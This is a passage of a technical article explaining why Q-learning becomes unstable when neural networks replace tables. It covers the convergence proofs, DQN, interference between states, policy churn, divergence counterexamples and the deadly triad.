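# Why Q-learning is harder with a neural network than with a table

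## From a table of values to a neural network

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It estimates how good each action is in each situation and improves the estimates with experience. Watkins (1989) introduced the method in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, along with a sketch of a proof that it works. The original form, tabular Q-learning, stores a separate number for every combination of situation and action, and under mild conditions these numbers converge to the correct ones. Most modern uses replace the table with a neural network because the table would be impossibly large, but the proof then no longer applies. A network trained by Q-learning can learn to play video games from the screen, but its estimates can also grow without limit, or its learning can stall for no visible reason.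 Almost all of these problems arise from differences between the network and the table, so this section begins with how the table works.

### States, actions and Q-values

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes a state s, a description of the current situation, and picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r, which is a number, and a new state s′. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square, the actions the four directions, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The theory assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A decision problem that satisfies this assumption is called a Markov decision process.

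The agent should maximise the total reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process never ends. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

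A Q-value is the estimated total future reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Q∗(s, a) is the true value when the agent acts optimally from then on. An agent that had Q∗ could choose the best action in any state by taking the one with the highest value, without planning ahead.

The true values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

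Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the reward and the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, but for γ below 1 exactly one set of values satisfies it. Someone who knew all the probabilities could find these values by starting from any guess and repeatedly computing the right-hand side, using each result as the next guess. Q-learning reaches the same values from the agent's own experience, without using the probabilities.

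### The update

After each step the agent changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The target is r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), or r alone if the episode ends at s′. The difference in the brackets, target minus current estimate, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The update leaves every other entry in the table unchanged.

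The target is partly a guess, because it includes the table's current estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from a move before the game ends, but an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for states that lead to it.

The agent also has to try actions that look bad, since their low estimates may be wrong. It usually does this through ε-greedy exploration, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest Q-value. The random moves do not distort the estimates, because the target uses the highest Q-value in the current table for the next state, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which means it learns about one way of acting from data produced by another.

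A chain of two states, A and B, illustrates the update. The agent starts at A, moves to B, and then moves to the goal, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Each state has only one action. Both table entries start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The agent learns as it moves, so it updates A before B on every pass.

| Passes completed | Q-value at A | Q-value at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
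| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.9 | 1 |

A's entry stays at 0 on the first pass, because B's entry is still 0 when A's is updated. B's entry then moves halfway to its target of 1. On the second pass, A's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and A's entry moves halfway there, to 0.225. On the third pass, the target rises to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and A's entry reaches 0.45. The effect of the reward spreads back one state per pass, so in a chain of fifty states the first entry would stay at 0 for forty-nine passes. A's target keeps changing during learning, but this does no harm here because B's value does not depend on A's.

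### Why the table converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992) turned the 1989 sketch into a full proof in *Q-Learning*. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and γ below 1. Under these assumptions, every entry of the table converges to its true value with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

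Watkins and Dayan's argument uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience (state, action, reward, next state, learning rate), and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial guesses at the bottom. To take an action from a given state, the player goes down through the deck to the latest card that matches the state and action, then tosses a coin weighted by that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below that one. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-values in the table after n steps are exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values.

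Two years later Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a second proof, which is more useful for seeing what a neural network upsets. It rests on contraction. Suppose that every entry of the table lies within some distance D of its true value. The largest of several numbers, each wrong by at most D, is itself wrong by at most D, and the target multiplies it by γ. So the average target is wrong by at most γD. In the chain, when B's entry is 0.5 too low, A's target is 0.45 too low. Written for any two tables Q and Q′, with F for the operation that replaces every entry by its average target (the Bellman operator):

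max |FQ − FQ′| ≤ γ max |Q − Q′|

The maximum is taken over all states and actions. Applying the operator to any two tables brings them closer together by this measure. The operator leaves Q∗ unchanged, so applying it to any other table brings that table closer to Q∗.

Q-learning, however, updates one entry at a time rather than applying the whole operator at once, and it moves that entry only part of the way towards a noisy sample of its target. Tsitsiklis handled this with a sequence of shrinking boxes. If every entry is within D of its true value, the entries lie in a box centred on the true values, and every average target lies in a smaller box. The box limits each entry separately, so an entry can move towards the smaller box whether or not the others have moved yet, and the order of updates hardly matters. After enough updates to every entry, they all lie in a box only slightly larger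 than the smaller one, and the argument repeats from there. Tsitsiklis also allowed targets computed from outdated entries, provided that old information eventually drops out of use, and let the agent choose what to try next based on what it has already seen, which the 1992 proof had implicitly excluded.

The remaining conditions keep this from stalling. The agent must keep visiting every entry, because an entry it stops visiting stays wrong and adds error to every target computed from it. The learning rates must add up to infinity, or the entry could stop short of its correct value. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the random errors average out. A rate of 1/(k + 1) on the k-th visit meets both learning-rate conditions. The fixed rate of 0.5 in the chain violates the second, and works only because nothing in the chain is random.

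### What the theorem leaves out

None of this indicates how long convergence takes. In the chain, a fixed rate of 0.5 brings the estimate for B within 0.001 of its true value in ten passes. With the schedule 1/(k + 1), which satisfies the conditions for convergence, the error after n passes is 1/(n + 1), so the same accuracy takes 999 passes.

The discount factor also affects how quickly the errors are guaranteed to shrink. Even applying the Bellman operator to every entry without noise is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis left the rate of convergence for further research, and remarked that Q-learning makes poor use of its data because it discards each piece of experience after using it once.

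Theorists have since filled part of the gap. They distinguish synchronous updating, which changes every entry in the table at each step, from asynchronous updating, which changes only one. *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2021) also covers the cases in between. An agent that learns as it acts updates asynchronously. For this case, *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Qu and Wierman, 2020) gives a bound on the error after a finite number of steps along a single path of experience. The bound was as sharp as the best one then available for synchronous updating. But bounds of this kind hold only if the agent can visit the whole table, which it cannot do in most problems of interest.

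### Why tables give way to networks

Much of this research used the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console whose screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. That allows 128 raised to the power 33,600 possible screens, a number with about 70,800 digits. This count overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those screens are visual static that no game would ever show. But a single screen also leaves out information the agent needs, such as which way a ball is flying. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore began by treating the entire history of screens and actions as the state, which means an agent never meets the same state twice within a game. A table of these states would need too much memory, but the bigger problem is that even with unlimited storage, nearly every entry would still hold its initial guess, because the agent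 would have visited it once or never.

The more fundamental problem is that a table does not generalise. If the agent learns to move the paddle left when the ball is at one spot, it has learned nothing about what to do when the ball is one pixel further over, because that position has a different row.

Function approximation addresses both problems by computing values from shared parameters, such as a network's weights, instead of storing each value separately. Q(s, a; θ) is the value that a network with weights θ assigns to action a in state s. The network that Mnih's group used in 2015 has about 1.7 million weights. It takes in four recent frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one number for each available action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Function approximation is attractive because the network gives similar values to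 states it represents similarly, including states the agent has never seen.

### The network's update and the broken proof

With a network the agent can no longer reach in and change one entry. It changes the weights instead, in whatever direction moves the value in question towards its target:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The bracket is the same TD error as before. ∇Q(s, a; θ) is the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how much the value of this state and action would rise if that weight rose slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes this update as resembling stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. The two differ because the weights θ appear in the target as well as in the estimate. True gradient descent on the squared TD error would take the gradient of both, whereas this rule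 treats the target as a constant and takes only the gradient of the estimate. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call methods of this kind semi-gradient methods.

The table is a special case. Let the weights be the table's entries themselves: the gradient is then 1 for the entry under revision and 0 for all the others, and the formula turns back into the tabular update. What the convergence proof needs from the table, and loses with a network, comes to this:

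- Entries no longer move alone. The weights are shared, so a step that corrects one value shifts others, possibly out of the box that the proof had them in. It can also shift the very target that the step was aiming at.
- A table can hold any set of values, Q∗ included. A network can hold only the sets that some choice of weights produces, and the result of applying the Bellman operator need not be among them.
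- The Bellman operator is still a contraction, but the agent now alternates it with a fitting step, and the two together need not be. Estimates can then diverge.
- How often the agent visits each state starts to matter for the outcome. In the table, frequent visits to one state merely speed up its entry. In a network the states compete for the same weights, and common ones pull harder than rare ones.
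- The step-size condition loses its meaning, because a pair of state and action has no learning rate of its own.

Q-learning also assumes the Markov property, which often fails in practice, though the network does not cause this. Four frames of a game, for example, are not its complete state, so the property holds only roughly.

The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so a network that breaks them may still converge, though without a guarantee. Watkins and Dayan stated in the original proof that their theorem assumes a look-up table, and noted that the 1989 thesis had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. The belief that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks is probably still common, since Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists it among the subject's practical pitfalls.

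### The deep Q-network

People had tried the combination long before it worked reliably. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon learned to play at a superhuman level with a small network and a related method. It learned the values of positions from its own play rather than off-policy. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice rolls provided the exploration. After others showed that Q-learning with a nonlinear network could diverge, most research turned to linear approximators, whose values are weighted sums of fixed features and which have better guarantees. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students who tried them anyway had confirmed this in their theses.

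The design that changed this opinion is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which a group at the company DeepMind published in two stages. The version of 2015 runs as follows, with θ⁻ for a second, older set of weights:

```
fill the network with random weights θ; set θ⁻ = θ; start an empty memory D
at every step:
    with probability ε take a random action a,
        otherwise the action a with the highest Q(s, a; θ)
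    observe reward r and next state s′; store (s, a, r, s′) in D
    draw a random batch of stored transitions from D
    for each transition in the batch, set the target
        y = r                              if the episode ended there
        y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)     otherwise
    take one gradient step on (y − Q(s, a; θ))², treating y as a constant
    every C updates: set θ⁻ = θ
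```

Most of this is Q-learning as already described. The first addition is the memory D. Training on random samples of stored transitions is called experience replay, and it is meant to break up the correlation between one step and the next. The second set of weights belongs to the target network, an older copy of the network used to compute the targets so that they stay fixed for a while. The 2013 algorithm by Mnih and colleagues used replay but had no target network, and computed targets from the current weights. Both versions lower ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Both also change every reward to 1, 0 or −1 during training so that the same learning rate can be used for games with very different scores.

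The 2013 agent trained on seven Atari games for 10 million frames each. It beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the test to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a new network on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, with γ = 0.99, and kept the design and settings the same across games. DQN beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 games. On 29, it scored more than three quarters as high as a professional human tester, with both scores measured from the level of random play. It made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, which demands long sequences of correct moves before any reward.

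## How an update for one state changes the values of others

A network computes all its values from the same weights, so updating one value changes others too. Researchers tend to call this effect generalisation when it helps and interference when it does harm. A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism, which is the same in both cases.

### The chain with shared weights

In the chain where A leads to B and B leads to the goal, we again use γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. Each state now has a feature vector of unit length instead of a table entry, and its value is a weighted sum of the features. The gradient of that value with respect to the weights is therefore the feature vector. Suppose the vectors for A and B are similar, with an inner product of 0.8 (it would be 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones).

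On the first pass, the update for A again changes nothing. The update for B then has a TD error of 1 and raises the value of B by 0.5. It also raises the value of A by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, before the agent has learned anything about A.

| Passes completed | A, table | A, shared weights | B, table | B, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.617 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
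| 4 | 0.619 | 0.802 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.012 |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing helps at first, since A's estimate rises about as far in two passes as it does in four with the table. But every update that raises A's estimate also raises B's, so B's estimate overshoots its true value, which never happens in the table. The overshoot shrinks with further passes.

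Updating A's value also moves its target. If an update raises A's value by some amount, B's value rises by 0.8 of that amount and A's target rises by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of it, so the gap between A's value and its target shrinks by only 28% as much as it would in a table. If B's feature vector were larger in magnitude, A's target could rise faster than A's value, which is one way for values to diverge.

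The early gain also depends on A and B having similar true values. Suppose that A led to a dead end worth 0. The first update for B would still raise the estimate for A to 0.4. The next update for A would lower that estimate to 0.2, but it would also lower the estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.34, even though the evidence about B was sound.

### The same effect for every state at once

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote this effect as a single formula. Let Q be the list of values for all state-action pairs. For a small learning rate, an average update changes it like this:

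Q_new ≈ Q + α K D (TQ − Q)

T is the Bellman operator (Tsitsiklis's F), so TQ − Q is the vector of average TD errors. D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each pair's share of the training data. Each entry of K is the inner product of the gradients for two pairs, which determines how much of a correction to one carries over to the other. In the chain, K has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. An update on B alone puts all of D's weight on B, and the formula reproduces the increases of 0.4 and 0.5.

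In a table, the gradients of two different entries are orthogonal, so K is diagonal and each error changes only its own entry.

In the formula, K represents function approximation, D off-policy data and T bootstrapping. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad because it can cause learning to diverge. If the data contain no example of some state-action pair, that pair's entry in D is zero. A table leaves the pair's value at its initial guess, but in a network, updates to other pairs still change it through K, and there is no data to correct the result.

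The formula is exact for a linear approximator, like the one in the chain. For a network, it holds only for small steps, and K changes as the weights change.

Gradient inner products are one way to quantify interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define interference by these inner products, while *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats them as a first-order approximation to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead compares the squared TD errors on stored transitions before and after an update, which takes less computation because it needs no extra gradients. In that paper's experiments, training the network to align its gradients reduced interference less than methods that lowered the error-based measure.

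### How little interference the guarantee allows

The convergence proof for tables rests on contraction, so Achiam and colleagues asked when the update above is still one. Their answer covers the case where K stays constant. Compare two lists of values that are at most a distance d apart. A pair's own update pulls its two values together, because the targets differ by at most γd. The updates for other pairs can push them apart: another pair's targets may differ by γd in one direction while its estimates differ by d in the other, which makes (1 + γ)d in total. The pull wins if, for every pair i,

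(1 + γ) Σ_j≠i |K_ij| ρ_j < (1 − γ) K_ii ρ_i

where ρ is the share of the data from each pair. The learning rate must also be small enough that α K_ii ρ_i stays below 1.

This condition allows very little interference. With equal shares and γ = 0.99, the off-diagonal entries in a row can sum to at most 0.01/1.99, or about 1/200, of the diagonal entry. With 1,000 state-action pairs, that is an average of about five millionths of the diagonal entry each. The entries linking successive frames of a video game are presumably larger than this by orders of magnitude.

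Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive", and it is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. At γ = 0.9 it would limit the chain's inner product to about 0.05, yet the chain converges with 0.8. Failing the condition therefore does not mean that a given network will diverge. The condition does explain why the tabular guarantee gives so little assurance for networks, and why that assurance shrinks as γ approaches 1.

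They also examined K in real, freshly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Off-diagonal entries grew relative to the diagonal as networks got deeper. These entries were usually largest with ReLU units, the standard kind, which output zero for any negative input, and were small with sine units.

The PreQN algorithm tries to cancel the effect that an update for one state has on the values of others. For each batch, it solves for adjusted TD errors that make the values in the batch move roughly as they would in a table. Without a target network, PreQN learned five simulated control tasks about as well as established methods, which is fair evidence that this effect matters. But it still diverged occasionally with ReLU networks, and it ran more than 50% slower than one of the methods it was compared with.

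Less interference is not always better. When Achiam and colleagues put sine units into TD3, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, the values followed their targets more closely but the scores were generally worse, although they had not retuned the settings. Bengio and colleagues found that TD learning easily leads to networks with low interference that generalise too little. A network that treated every state separately would generalise no better than a table and would need much more computation.

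### An easy task that a better fit makes worse

This problem long predates deep learning. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore (1995) replaced the table with standard curve-fitting methods on problems simple enough to solve exactly. They used value iteration with a known model, so neither exploration nor random rewards could have caused the problem. In each round, they used the current fit to compute new targets for a sample of states, then fitted the approximator to those targets.

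One task was a square with the goal in its upper right corner, and each step of length 0.05 cost 0.5. The true cost of reaching the goal from a point (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y, a plane that linear and quadratic regression can both represent exactly. But linear regression took more than 500 rounds to reach it, and quadratic regression diverged even though it fitted the targets better at every round.

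Only the final result of the exact calculation is a plane. After 12 rounds the calculation accounts for only 12 steps, so every distant state has a cost of 6, and the surface is a plateau that bends down to 0 near the goal. A quadratic fitted to be flat in the middle and bend down at one corner also sags at the opposite corner. The sag makes the estimated cost at that far corner too low, the next round of targets spreads the error to neighbouring states, and the sag deepens. The resulting policy moves away from the goal.

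| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Square with costly puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car on a hill | not reported | not reported | good | diverged |

Boyan and Moore called a run "lucky" if it fitted the intermediate values badly but still ended with an optimal policy. Locally weighted regression, which fits each point mainly from its neighbours, could match the final values for the puddle task almost perfectly, but it diverged before reaching them. When Boyan and Moore replaced the bootstrapped targets with the costs of simulated paths to the goal, the same approximators reached near-optimal policies in every case. The approximators could therefore represent the answers, and failed only when their training targets included their own earlier errors.

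Sutton (1995) responded with a paper also called *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which reported success on all of these control tasks. It used sparse coarse coding, in which each state activates a few of many overlapping cells. An update therefore changes the values of only nearby states, and most of K's off-diagonal entries are zero. Sutton's result shows that bootstrapping can work with shared weights, but it doesn't settle whether it can work with a deep network, where one update can change the value of every state.

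### Small gaps between actions

Interference changes behaviour only when it changes which action has the highest value. How easily that happens depends on the action gap, the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions.

In games, the difference between the values of two actions is often tiny. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.605, and standing still for one step first makes it worth 0.599. An error of just over 1% in either value can therefore reverse their order, while an update that shifts both values equally leaves the order unchanged, however large the shift. One wasted step barely reduces the return, but an agent that makes the same mistake whenever it is in that state never reaches the reward.

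*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward at the risk of ending up in a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε, so a value error of ε is enough to make the agent always eat, which is the worst possible policy. The paper's remedy lowers the values of inferior actions while keeping the best action on top. In one version, if an action leaves the state unchanged, the target uses the value of repeating that action instead of the value of switching to the best one. For γ near 1, this almost doubles the gap between the two actions' values in the cake example. On 60 Atari games, agents that differed from DQN only in using such a rule significantly outperformed it.

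### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often an agent's preferred actions change. They trained two agents on 15 Atari games with three seeds each. One was Double DQN, a close variant of DQN. The other was R2D2, a larger agent that has a memory and learns from 192 copies of the game in parallel. When the target network was exactly one update behind the current network, they compared the two networks' preferred actions on stored states.

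A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. A Double DQN update uses 32 transitions, so hardly any of the affected states were in the batch. At this rate, the preferred action in each state changes about a million times over ten million updates. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states late in training, when play was arguably optimal.

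Almost no practitioners expected updates to change the preferred action in so many states so quickly. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues let Double DQN train for 50 million frames on five games and then changed one thing at a time. Fixing the data distribution made little difference. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had actually received also made little difference, so churn, unlike divergence, does not depend on bootstrapping. Switching from deep learning to a linear approximator reduced churn dramatically, and one of the gap-widening rules reduced it substantially. They conclude that churn most likely needs both a network in which any update can affect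 every state and a noisy learning process.

Some of this change seems to help the agent. A rapidly changing policy tries many different actions, and in many games Double DQN did well with ε = 0, meaning no random moves after the first 2% of training. When it chose its actions with the target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, performance sometimes fell even with random moves. With neither the rapid policy changes nor random moves, performance collapsed in most games.

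However, DQN produces far more churn than the benefit requires. Choosing actions with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the benefit. Many changes are also harmless because the actions involved are about equally good.

### Reducing churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn compounds: an unintended change in values alters the next targets and actions, which bias the next update. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the replay memory at each update and penalises the network for changing its values there:

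loss = usual TD loss + λ × average of (Q(s, a; θ_t) − Q(s, a; θ_t−1))²

Here θ_t−1 denotes the weights from one update earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN reduced churn in Double DQN and improved its learning speed and final scores. For TD3 and a similar method, SAC, penalising changes in the values helped only slightly, possibly because their slowly updated target networks already dampen these changes.

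*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that face one task after another, where growing churn accompanies a declining ability to learn. The penalty pushes K's off-diagonal entries towards zero, which makes the network behave more like a table. It raised Double DQN's average score on a sequence of three MinAtar games from 22.0 to 29.5 over twelve seeds. Most of the other tests used PPO, a method that trains the policy directly, and the penalised agent had the best overall scores on two groups of tasks. It started slowly on a task that needs a lot of exploration. Tang and colleagues suspect that the penalty also slows the spread of exploratory behaviour, which would fit the Atari results on churn.

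Two papers from 2026 address churn in other ways. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* changes the network instead of the loss, mixing a fixed pathway with a learned one in each layer. This puts an upper bound on churn, and the networks perform about as well as the leading alternatives. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* lets the values change but holds the policy fixed until they settle. PPO with this delay found the optimal policy in a small four-room maze. Without the delay, PPO changed its policy based on inaccurate early values, began to avoid the regions where they were wrong, and so never collected the data to correct them.

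An agent can also make its choice of action less sensitive to small changes in value. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose actions at random but favour those with higher values. A temperature controls how strongly they do so, and a higher temperature makes their choices more random. The paper proves that if the temperature rises in proportion to the largest difference between two sets of values, the resulting policies stay within a fixed distance of each other. It focuses on differences between separate training runs, but the proof holds for any two sets of values, including those before and after an update. However, the paper also shows that simply raising the temperature can hurt learning and amplify off-policy errors.

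## How value estimates grow without limit

In the chain of A and B, sharing weights did no lasting harm because the two feature vectors had the same length. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example in which the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's, and the estimates can grow without limit. The example has no rewards, no randomness and only one weight, so only the update itself can cause the growth.

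### Two states and one weight

Suppose state s1 leads to s2, and s2 leads back to itself. Each state has one action and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight w supplies both estimates, w for s1 and 2w for s2. Setting w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

Suppose that training updates only s1. The target is γ × 2w, the estimate is w and the gradient is 1, so the semi-gradient update is

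w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

For any γ above 1/2, this update moves w away from 0, whatever its sign. Raising the estimate for s1 by 1 raises its target by 2γ, which is 1.98 at γ = 0.99, so each update widens the gap between the estimate and its target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500.

Updates of s2 pull w back. There the target is 2γw, the estimate is 2w and the gradient is 2, which gives a change in proportion to 4(γ − 1)w. One update of each state therefore adds up to

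(2γ − 1)w + 4(γ − 1)w = (6γ − 5)w

If both states are updated equally often, the estimates still grow when γ exceeds 5/6. At γ = 0.99, an update of s1 makes them grow with a strength of 0.98, and an update of s2 shrinks them with a strength of only 0.04, so it takes about 25 updates of s2 to offset one of s1. An agent that follows the chain makes enough updates of s2, because it passes through s1 once and then stays in s2.

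The table below gives the estimate for s1, starting from w = 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. In the last column, two separate table entries replace the shared weight, starting at the same estimates of 1 and 2.

| Rounds | s1 only | s1 once, s2 once | s1 once, s2 40 times | Separate entries, once each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 107 | 88 | 0.035 | 1.90 |
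| 100 | 11,500 | 7,700 | 0.0013 | 1.81 |

With separate entries, the estimate for s1 first rises towards the wrong estimate for s2. But the entry for s2 shrinks by 0.1% at each update, because its target is 0.99 times its current value, and the entry for s1 then falls too. After 10,000 rounds both are about 0.0001. If training never updates s2, the entry for s1 settles at 1.98, which is wrong but finite.

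A slightly more flexible approximator can also change whether the estimates diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) added a second weight u, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values at first seemed to diverge, then fell back and converged to 0. With two weights, the ratio between the estimates can change. Computing the target from an older copy of w, however, only slows the growth.

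### Baird's counterexample

Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that value estimates can diverge even when the approximator can represent the true values exactly. In its usual form, it has seven states and eight weights. The estimate for each of the first six states is 2w_i + w_8, and the estimate for the seventh is w_7 + 2w_8. These weights can produce any set of seven values, including the true ones, which are again all 0.

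One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The training policy takes the second action six times out of seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. The estimates, however, are for a policy that always moves to the seventh state.

If w_7 starts at 10 and every other weight at 1, the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. With γ = 0.99, each of the first six states has a target of 11.88 and a TD error of 8.88. All six corrections increase the shared weight w_8, which counts double in the seventh estimate. The seventh state's TD error is only −0.12, far too small to offset this. One sweep updates all seven states at once with a learning rate of 0.01. It raises the first six estimates from 3 to 3.89 and the seventh from 12 to 13.06, so the six TD errors grow to 9.04. Further sweeps make the estimates grow without limit.

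### Divergence on the policy's own data

In both examples, states appear in the training data in different proportions than they would under the policy being evaluated. Another example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows that a nonlinear approximator can diverge even without this mismatch.

The process has three states in a ring. At each step it either stays put or moves to the next state, with equal probability, and all rewards are 0. The value estimates for the three states define a point in space, and the approximator's single weight sets how far along a spiral that point lies. The spiral winds slowly outwards around the origin, in the plane where the three estimates sum to 0.

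The target for each state is the discounted average of its own estimate and its neighbour's. Averaging rotates the point that represents the estimates by 60 degrees around the origin and roughly halves its distance from it, so the targets are closer to the right answer. But the update can move the estimates only along the spiral, and moving round towards the targets also takes them slightly outwards. The new targets are again 60 degrees ahead, so the next update does the same. The estimates grow without limit, even though the data come from the policy whose values they estimate.

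Nobody would choose such a curve in practice. It does rule out a general proof that on-policy learning converges with any smooth approximator.

### The deadly triad

The two-state example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which are together called the deadly triad. Removing any one of them makes the value estimates converge, for a different reason in each case.

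Replacing function approximation with a table restores the contraction. In their survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, Chen and Maguluri (2026) explain that if the average step contracts under some measure of distance, the expected error shrinks even when each step is noisy. With a constant learning rate, the error falls to a level proportional to that rate, and with a suitably decreasing rate, it goes to 0.

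Without bootstrapping, the target for s1 is the total reward the agent collected, which is 0. Each update then shrinks w by 10%. This is ordinary regression, in which the targets do not depend on the weights. But total rewards are noisy and are known only when the episode ends.

On-policy data help because they update s2 often enough. A more general argument covers linear approximators. Suppose we measure the size of a list of values by the average of their squares, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Replacing each value by the average value of the next state cannot increase this size, because the next states occur with the same frequencies as the current ones. Discounting reduces the size, and fitting a linear approximator under the same weighting cannot increase it, so the combined step is still a contraction.

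The first step of the argument fails with other weightings. If both states count equally, their values of 1 and 2 have a mean square of 2.5. Their next states both have a value of 2, which gives a mean square of 4. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces this only to 3.92, still more than 2.5.

The usual claim that any two parts of the triad are safe together thus holds for linear approximators but not for every nonlinear one. DQN has all three parts, and it is even more off-policy than tabular Q-learning because its replay memory holds data from older policies. But each part is a matter of degree, so we can ask how much of each a network can have before its value estimates diverge.

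### How often deep Q-learning diverges

Van Hasselt's group answered this with a large experiment on DQN in 2018. They varied how the target is computed (four ways), the number of rewards n that it adds up before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network (four sizes) and how the replay memory is sampled (seven ways). They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs of roughly 20 million frames each.

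DQN limits rewards, so with γ = 0.99 no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues called any estimate beyond that bound soft divergence, whether or not it later recovered. The values an agent can attain are usually much smaller, so a run could overestimate badly without meeting this definition.

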